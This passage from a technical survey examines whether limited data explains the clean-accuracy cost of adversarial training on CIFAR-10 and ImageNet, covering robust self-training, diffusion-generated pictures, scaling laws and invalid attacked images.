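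In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues used these 500,000 pictures to measure both clean and robust accuracy. They tried robust training with the projected-gradient method of Mądry and colleagues and with TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty for how much an attack changes the predicted probabilities.

| CIFAR-10, radius 8 | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
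| Normal training | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Normal self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Projected-gradient training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, projected gradient | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra pictures raised clean and robust accuracy for both methods. For a fair comparison, normal training should also use these pictures, which raise its clean accuracy to 96.4%. The gap in clean accuracy then shrinks from 7.9 to 4.6 points with projected-gradient training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points with TRADES. Even with the extra pictures, both robust models have lower clean accuracy than the normal model trained without them, which Theorem 2 would rule out in linear regression.

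The projected-gradient comparison is less exact because the training differed. The figures without extra pictures match those of Mądry and colleagues, who trained only on attacked pictures, while the robust self-training run put half its weight on unaltered pictures. This may account for some of its higher clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues provide a closer comparison for TRADES. Their normal model improved from about 96.0% to 96.4% with the extra pictures. They list 84.9% for TRADES without them, so the gap between the normal and robust models fell from 11.1 to 6.7 points.

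A different training procedure can also reduce the gap without more data. Raghunathan and colleagues list 93.6% clean and 45.1% robust accuracy for interpolated adversarial training, which trains on blends of pictures. Its clean accuracy is 6.3 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and its robust accuracy is almost the same, although the architecture is different. A shortage of labels therefore probably doesn't explain all of the original 7.9-point gap.

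The improvement in robust accuracy does not seem to result from testing with weak attacks. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) tested TRADES models against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. With the same 500,000 pictures, robust accuracy rose from 49.2% to 58.6% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. Carmon and colleagues also used a method that proves robustness instead of testing it. The share of test pictures with answers proven correct at radius 2 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%.

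Each extra picture helps less as more are added. Carmon and colleagues got about half the benefit from the first 100,000, though they warned that the tuning of their training settings made the trend hard to measure. It also matters which pictures are added. Ghosh and colleagues grouped the pictures by a normally trained network's internal features and favoured those almost equally close to two groups, which are likely to be near a decision boundary. Clean accuracy reached 88.7% with 100,000 pictures chosen this way, compared with 87.1% with 100,000 random ones.

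### Smaller perturbations and rotations

At smaller radii, robust self-training comes much closer to removing the cost. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network on the full CIFAR-10 training set:

| Training | Clean, radius 1 | Robust, radius 1 | Clean, radius 2 | Robust, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.6% | near 0% | 94.6% | near 0% |
| Adversarial | 94.2% | 85.6% | 92.7% | 77.9% |
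| Robust self-training | 95.6% | 88.7% | 95.2% | 83.5% |

Robust self-training beat normal training on clean accuracy at both radii, but normal training did not use the extra unlabelled pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues do not report normal self-training for this network. In the experiments at radius 8, the extra pictures raised normal accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the baseline. With a similar increase for this network, normal training would be between 0.6 points behind robust self-training and 0.3 points ahead at radius 1, and between 0.1 points behind and 0.7 points ahead at radius 2. The gap in clean accuracy may therefore have closed.

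Robust self-training helped most when labels were scarce. Compared with adversarial training, it improved clean accuracy by about three times as many points on small subsets of CIFAR-10 as on large ones. Robust accuracy rose by about 15 points on small subsets and 5 on larger ones. This fits the limited-data explanation, since adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy most on small subsets.

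Raghunathan and colleagues then tried an adversary who could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%, and raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%, even though it pulls the robust model towards a normal one. When training used one random transformation per picture, self-training raised clean accuracy from 95.1% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 67.7% to 70.9%. Again, the experiment didn't include a normally trained model with the same extra pictures, so these figures don't show how much of the increase in clean accuracy depends on robust training.

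### Stability without pseudo-labels

Training can also use unlabelled pictures to enforce stability without pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues trained a model to keep its predictions on these pictures constant under attack, without requiring them to match a normal model's predictions. Adding the pictures raised robust accuracy from 55.4% with TRADES alone to 56.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 83.2%.

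Linear regression suggests why. If we drop the pseudo-label term in the three-parameter example and choose the shortest invariant interpolator, we get the augmented fit, because the choice among stable functions again depends on the inductive bias. The pseudo-labels replace that bias with a preference for functions that predict like the normal model on typical inputs.

### Estimated covariance, noise and inconsistent perturbations

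Perfect knowledge of $\Sigma$ is probably the least restrictive assumption of Theorem 2. Suppose the example has $m$ unlabelled Gaussian inputs and uses their average squared difference from the pseudo-labels. For $m$ above 2, the expected clean error is

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1 + \frac{10}{m-2}\right).$$

With four or more unlabelled inputs, the error is below the normal fit's error of 1, and with 100 it is 0.10, close to the limit of 0.09. A model with more undetermined directions needs more inputs, because the sample has to vary in all of those directions.

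Label noise is harder to deal with. As with the augmented fit, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training output carries over into the first two weights. The normal fit still has a clean error of 1, while robust self-training has $\tfrac{1}{11} + \tfrac{10}{11}\sigma^2$, leaving out the error in the third weight, which is the same for both. When $\sigma^2$ exceeds 1, robust self-training is less accurate than normal training, however many unlabelled inputs it has.

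*Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) gives a lower bound that applies to every estimator in a noisy linear problem. With $p$ parameters, $n$ labelled inputs and $n_1$ unlabelled ones, the excess error is at least of the order of the larger of

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p\,R^2}{n+n_1},$$

where $R$ reflects the size of the true parameter. Unlabelled inputs reduce the second term, which comes from not knowing how the inputs vary. Only labels reduce the first.

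*Unlabeled Data Help* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for classification. When labelled samples far outnumber dimensions, unlabelled inputs can reduce the excess robust error by a constant factor but cannot make it fall at a faster rate as data accumulates. This is compatible with the Gaussian theorem of Carmon and colleagues, which covers the case of many more dimensions than labels. Unlabelled data did improve the rate in Xing and colleagues' analysis when each input came with an extra attribute related to its label. In their example, the model predicts a person's gender from hairstyle, and unlabelled photographs help because they also show the face.

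If a perturbation changes the correct output, $\theta^*$ is no longer an invariant interpolator and step 2 of the proof fails. Suppose the adversary in the example adds or subtracts $(1, 1, 1)$, which changes the correct output by 2. Invariance then requires the first two weights to sum to −1, and clean error rises from 1 to 3.73. Adding unlabelled data only enforces this wrong requirement at more inputs. This could cause some of the remaining gap at radius 8, but the CIFAR-10 results cannot separate its effect from those of noise, imperfect pseudo-labels or the training procedure.

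### Mistaken pseudo-labels

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, pseudo-labels worked almost as well as true labels. Carmon and colleagues started with 73,000 labelled pictures and added 531,000 more, once with pseudo-labels and once with true labels. Robust accuracy at radius 4 rose from 75.3% to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and to 86.4% with true labels. Clean accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.1% with pseudo-labels and to 97.5% with true labels. Ghosh and colleagues also found negligible differences between pseudo-labels and true labels on SVHN.

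Carmon and colleagues then kept only 8,000 of CIFAR-10's labels and used them to generate pseudo-labels. With the 500,000 extra pictures, this gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training on all 50,000 labels. The figure of 8,000 somewhat understates the number of labels required, because the classifier that selected the extra pictures was also trained on CIFAR-10 labels.

These experiments use accurate pseudo-labels, and the theory that relies most heavily on unlabelled data assumes them too. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) proves that unlabelled data alone can turn a method robust on only a small share of inputs into one robust on most. The proof repeatedly applies the method to fresh pseudo-labelled inputs. It requires a pseudo-labeller that makes few mistakes on unaltered inputs and a method that tolerates those mistakes.

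With inaccurate pseudo-labels, more unlabelled data may not help at all. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows this for ordinary self-training, using the task of estimating an average. If the pseudo-labeller's predictions are too high by 1 on average and unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones, the estimate stays almost 1 too high at any sample size. The wrong labels in the Gaussian problem did not cause this problem because they were equally common in both classes and so did not change the direction of the class centre.

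Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to measure the pseudo-labeller's average error on the labelled inputs and subtract it:

$$\frac{1}{m+n}\sum_{\text{all inputs}}\hat f(x) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled inputs}}\big(\hat f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

They extended this correction to general losses and found that it outperformed ordinary self-training on photographs and driving data. Their guarantee assumes that the pseudo-labeller did not train on the same labelled inputs. A network that fits its training labels perfectly, as the CIFAR-10 networks did, has no errors on those labels to subtract. Applying the correction to robust self-training would therefore mean holding back some of the scarce labels from the pseudo-labeller's training.

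### Unlabelled inputs from another distribution

Zhu and colleagues' basic correction also requires the labelled and unlabelled inputs to have the same distribution, as does Theorem 2. In the three-parameter example, let $r$ be the variance of the second coordinate divided by that of the first among the unlabelled inputs. The clean error of robust self-training is then

$$\frac{11}{(1+r)^2}.$$

The test inputs have $r = 10$, and unlabelled inputs with the same $r$ give an error of 0.09. A moderate mismatch still keeps the error below the normal fit's 1, as long as $r$ for the unlabelled inputs is above about 2.3. At $r = 1$, the unlabelled inputs don't help, and the error is 2.75, the same as for the augmented fit. Swapping the two variances, so that $r = 0.1$, raises the error to 9.09, because the model then matches the normal fit in the direction that hardly matters on test inputs.

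Pseudo-labels can also be less accurate when the unlabelled data comes from a different distribution. *C-Score* (2026), which concerns ordinary training, warns that a model's confidence may then no longer reliably indicate whether its pseudo-labels are correct. Many methods use confidence to decide which pseudo-labels to keep, so they may keep incorrect ones.

A classifier picked the 500,000 extra pictures out of a larger collection, so they are similar to CIFAR-10 but not a sample from the same distribution. Carmon and colleagues tested how much this matters by mixing in random pictures from that collection. Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when only half the pictures were relevant. But these tests measured robust accuracy, and a mixture that improves it could still widen the gap in clean accuracy.

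## Is limited data what costs real image classifiers their accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between normal and adversarial training narrows as the labelled training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues measured this in 2019 by training networks both ways on subsets of the 50,000 training images, with perturbations of several sizes. They concluded that more data should eliminate the gap. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues found the same trend and extrapolated it to unlimited data.

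Extrapolation can't settle the matter, as two invented curves illustrate. One follows a power law down to zero, and the other levels off at two percentage points:

| Training pictures | Gap that goes to zero | Gap that levels off at 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 25,000 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| 50,000 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 million | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 2.1 |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the measured accuracy of a network that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 0.3 points. With that much error, no experiment on subsets could distinguish these two curves. The subsets do show that limited data causes some of the gap, because the gap shrinks with more data, which would not happen if conflicting labels or a small model class were the only cause.

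### Fifty million generated pictures

Researchers now have far more than 50,000 training pictures, because they generate them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into new ones. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list results for adversarial training with such pictures at radius 8, tested with AutoAttack:

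| Network | Generated pictures | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer | 20 million | 500 | 92.21% | 66.41% |
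| Vision transformer | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Vision transformer, extra training signal | 50 million | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network, and the numbers in its name give its depth and width. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. An epoch here means 50,000 pictures, whatever the size of the training set.

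Some rows differ in only one factor, so comparing them shows that factor's effect. Doubling the training length with one million images raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, the transformer scored 1.1 points higher than the largest WideResNet on clean accuracy and 0.6 higher on robust accuracy. The extra training signal added another 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 of robust accuracy.

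The effect of data is harder to isolate. Going from one million to 20 million pictures raised clean accuracy by 1.0 points and robust accuracy by 3.4, but the network also trained three times as long. Doubling the training time had done little with one million pictures, so most of the increase probably came from the data. The first million pictures helped much more. Clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher with them than without them, although the network trained without them was also slightly different and trained for half as long.

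### Normal training on the same pictures

The best clean accuracy in the table, 95.13%, almost equals the 95.2% of the normally trained network from 2019. The comparison is unfair to normal training because the older network was trained without generated pictures. Huang and colleagues' tables list only adversarially trained networks, so they don't show the gap in clean accuracy between normal and adversarial training.

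Normal training would probably improve too. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) tested normal training on CIFAR-10 plus up to a million images from the same type of generator. Clean accuracy rose clearly, even when training already used standard augmentation such as shifted and mirrored copies.

The closest published figure for a baseline is 96.4%, which normal self-training reached with 500,000 extra real pictures. If a normally trained transformer did as well with generated pictures, the clean gap would be about 1.3 points. A stronger baseline would widen the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. A gap of one to several points therefore seems more likely than no gap, but it is probably well below the original 7.9 points.

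The gap is probably larger on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues started from networks that had already learned from a large collection of unlabelled pictures, then trained them adversarially at radius 4:

| ImageNet, radius 4 | ConvNeXt, clean | ConvNeXt, robust | Transformer, clean | Transformer, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.9% | 49.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| With the extra signal | 74.5% | 51.8% | 76.2% | 53.0% |
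| With 4 million generated pictures | 74.4% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| With both | 76.3% | 56.4% | 76.9% | 55.5% |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. Normally trained networks of this size usually exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet, so a gap of several points remains. Normal accuracy can also rise, since *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) found that generated pictures improve normal training on ImageNet too.

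This is only weak evidence against the limited-data explanation. The four million generated pictures are only about three times the original ImageNet training set, whereas the 50 million for CIFAR-10 are a thousand times the original. ImageNet also has only about 1,300 real pictures per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, and the best clean accuracy Huang and colleagues reached on it at radius 8 was just under 70%, with one million generated pictures. But datasets with many classes also have more classes that look alike, which makes it easier for a perturbation to change the correct label.

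### A generator that saw nothing new

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) confirms that the generator behind the CIFAR-10 pictures was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Its pictures therefore contain no information about cats or trucks beyond what the original 50,000 images and the generator's design provide. If the problem with adversarial training was a lack of information, it is puzzling that these pictures help so much.

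Researchers can sometimes bring in outside information when they select generated pictures. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) scored its generated pictures with a classifier first trained on 940 million other pictures, then dropped the lowest-scoring fifth. But generated pictures also help without such a filter.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, trained a separate generator from scratch on each training set, then trained classifiers normally on the real and generated pictures together. Accuracy improved on photographs and on microscope pictures of blood cells. On the blood cells, it rose from 97.83% to 98.56% with four generated pictures for every real one. The generated pictures were far from perfect copies of the real distribution, since another network could tell them from real pictures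 more than 98% of the time on CIFAR-10.

They also estimated how many generated pictures replace a given number of real ones. For CIFAR-10 with $n$ original pictures, the number of generated pictures $g$ that matches $r$ additional real ones is roughly

$$\frac{g}{n} \approx 0.88^{\,n/5000}\left(2.53^{\,r/n} - 1\right).$$

With 5,000 original pictures, matching 5,000 real ones takes about 6,700 generated pictures, and matching 15,000 takes about 67,000. The formula from Wang and colleagues is a rough fit. They report that generated pictures are always worth less than real ones, but with 25,000 originals, their formula equates 20,000 generated pictures with 25,000 real ones.

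*Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* offers a partial explanation. In its theory, generated samples can reduce error by a constant factor, though they do not make it fall at a faster rate as real data accumulates. The reduction matters most when a model is overfitting, and adversarially trained networks overfit badly, so they have more to gain. The generator also has to be good. With standard augmentation, images from an older type of generator always lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

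The linear examples suggest that using information about how the inputs vary can also improve accuracy. In the three-parameter problem, choosing the norm to match the input covariance cut clean error from 2.75 to 0.09 without any new labels. A diffusion model captures much more about how images vary than a covariance does, so training on its output may likewise steer the classifier towards a better function.

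Huang and colleagues' extra training signal supports this idea because it improves accuracy without added pictures. They add a little noise to each training picture, feed it to the generator, and record the generator's internal features. While the classifier trains on attacked pictures, a second loss pushes it to produce features from which a small network can predict the generator's. With only the original 50,000 pictures, this raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%.

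With one million generated images, features from a classifier trained on noisy images gave 62.62% robust accuracy, compared with 64.09% for the generator's features and 63.35% for no extra signal. Training a model to generate images therefore seems to produce useful features that it doesn't learn when trained to label them.

So at least 4.6 points of the adversarially trained network's clean error came from how it used its data. This is compatible with a finite-sample trade-off, because one procedure can need more samples than another even when the smaller sample contains enough information. But "too little data" is an incomplete diagnosis, because the original pictures were too few for standard adversarial training, while a better procedure reached a lower clean error with the same pictures.

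### Changing the data while holding compute fixed

Larger training sets usually come with larger networks and longer training. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) separated these factors, using networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. This limit makes it possible to prove that small perturbations cannot change the predicted label. They measured certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a proof that no perturbation of Euclidean length up to about 0.14, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, can change the label.

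Each time the CIFAR-10 training set was halved, the number of passes over it was doubled, so total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. More passes over the same data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. The networks could also fit the training set robustly, so their size was not the limiting factor.

Prach and Lampert trained the same network to either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified robustness or 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy by changing one number in the loss. The 16-point drop in clean accuracy therefore came from the training objective and how well its solution generalised, not from the architecture.

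They also constructed a problem in which robust learning needs an enormous sample. Each input has one tiny coordinate and many large ones, which are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate always matches that label. A classifier that uses the tiny coordinate is perfect on unaltered inputs, but an adversary can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule one pattern at a time.

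With 20 large coordinates, there are about a million patterns. A learner that ignores the tiny coordinate, memorises the patterns it has seen and guesses on the rest has a clean error of 48% with 50,000 samples, 19% with a million and 0.4% with five million. The gap closes with enough data, but each additional large coordinate doubles the number of samples needed.

CIFAR-10 resembles this problem to some extent. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in pixel space by how much the pictures vary along them, then trained networks on pictures reduced to some of these directions:

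| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, normal training | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The faintest directions contain only 2% of the variance, yet they are enough for 85% clean accuracy. A robust classifier can't rely on them, because a small perturbation can overwhelm them. Tsipras and colleagues used this kind of useful but fragile pattern to construct a permanent trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

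The first row suggests that a model can give up these directions without losing much accuracy. Without them, normal training still reached 91%, 3 points below its accuracy on complete pictures. The permanent loss of accuracy could be larger, since the 512 strong directions may also contain patterns too faint to survive an attack.

### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

If data were the only obstacle, robust accuracy should keep rising towards clean accuracy as the training set grows. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated where it would stop. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with a scaling law. For perfect pictures, the law is

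$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. Worse pictures raise both $B$ and $E$. As the network and the dataset grow without limit, only $E$ remains, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Their best network reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, making it more robust than the best transformer of Huang and colleagues but less accurate on unaltered pictures. Getting close to the limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as that network needed. Extrapolating that far depends heavily on the assumed formula. The law also describes a loss that mixes clean and attacked pictures, so it doesn't predict the gap in clean accuracy.

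*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a later study, provides little evidence on this point. It compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate. But the attacks were visible changes such as masks and unusual styles, and most of the models had not been trained adversarially.

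To find out why robust accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled them. The three people averaged about 64% correct, and each scored at least 21 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit of the scaling law.

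The team classed a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

These pictures undermine the argument from human vision. If people see a different animal after an attack of radius 8, the perturbation is not consistent, so the clean gap may not be zero even with unlimited data.

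The study was small, and its viewers were three members of the research team, who are not a neutral sample. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people find some of them hard to classify even before an attack. However, the attacks were designed to fool a network, and attacks designed to fool people might produce more invalid pictures.

Invalid test pictures directly limit robust accuracy, but they reduce clean accuracy only if similar pictures appear during training, where the network has to give an altered picture its old label. Bartoldson and colleagues' preliminary results indicate that training attacks can create such pictures too. If so, more data would also bring more wrong labels. This could partly explain why the loss of accuracy is so much smaller at radius 1 or 2, although a shortage of data would also do less harm at a smaller radius.

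### Hard pictures, missing features and the training objective

Some recent work blames the loss of accuracy on which pictures the network learns from, or on what adversarial training asks of it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network got them wrong during training. They then trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest:

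| Training pictures | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 16.8 points |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 57.7 points |

Both rows have the same number of labels, but the gap is more than three times as large with hard pictures, so sample size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost. Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can only memorise hard pictures. Under attack, their network got nearly all of the 5,000 hardest pictures right when it had trained on them, but almost none when they were left out of the training set.

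Removing the hardest 10,000 pictures raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 left clean accuracy unchanged. The network therefore lacked informative pictures, which fits the limited-data explanation better than a simple count of samples does. But hard pictures may also be the ones whose correct label an attack can most easily change, and this experiment can't distinguish the two causes.

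Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, propose that adversarially trained networks fail to learn some useful features at all. Suppose a car is recognisable by its wheels or its headlights. In their model, 60% of pictures show both features, 20% show only the wheels and 20% only the headlights. A network that has learned only wheels gets the headlights-only pictures wrong, so normal training pushes it to learn headlights too.

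When a model first learns a feature, an adversary can easily disrupt it. Using the feature helps with the 20% of pictures that show only headlights, but it gives the adversary a new target in the 60% that show both features. With the constants in Zhou and Pei's example, learning the second feature lowers normal training error by 0.20 but raises robust training error by about 0.15. Adversarial training minimizes robust error, so it doesn't reward starting to learn the feature.

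This condition depends on the proportions of the different pictures, not their number. Alone, it predicts that more pictures of the same kind would not close the gap, so the narrowing gap on CIFAR-10 subsets suggests it is not a complete explanation. The model also leaves out memorisation, which real networks do extensively. Still, Zhou and Pei improved both kinds of accuracy without new data by using a normally trained network's predictions to guide adversarial training. Their method resembles robust self-training but uses pictures that already have labels.

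The training objective itself may also be too strict. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the training attack from radius 8 to 0.8 on pictures near the decision boundary, defined as those the model classified correctly but an attack of radius 0.8 could make it misclassify. Clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the attack on the other pictures badly damaged robustness.

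Since the training set stayed the same, this part of the clean error came from attacking pictures where the attack brought almost no benefit. A larger training set might have reduced the same error, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss of accuracy would persist with unlimited data. The paper's own theory suggests that it wouldn't, because in the setting it uses, Schmidt and colleagues' two Gaussian classes, additional unlabelled inputs are enough to close the gap between clean and robust error.

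The generator's features, a normal network's guidance and weaker attacks near the boundary all reduce clean error when the amount of data is fixed. These results don't establish whether the original problem was a flawed objective or a shortage of data. To distinguish the two, researchers have to test the same change at several training set sizes, alongside normal training on the same pictures. If the advantage shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, the change was compensating for a small sample, but if it remains, the objective of standard adversarial training favours a less accurate function.
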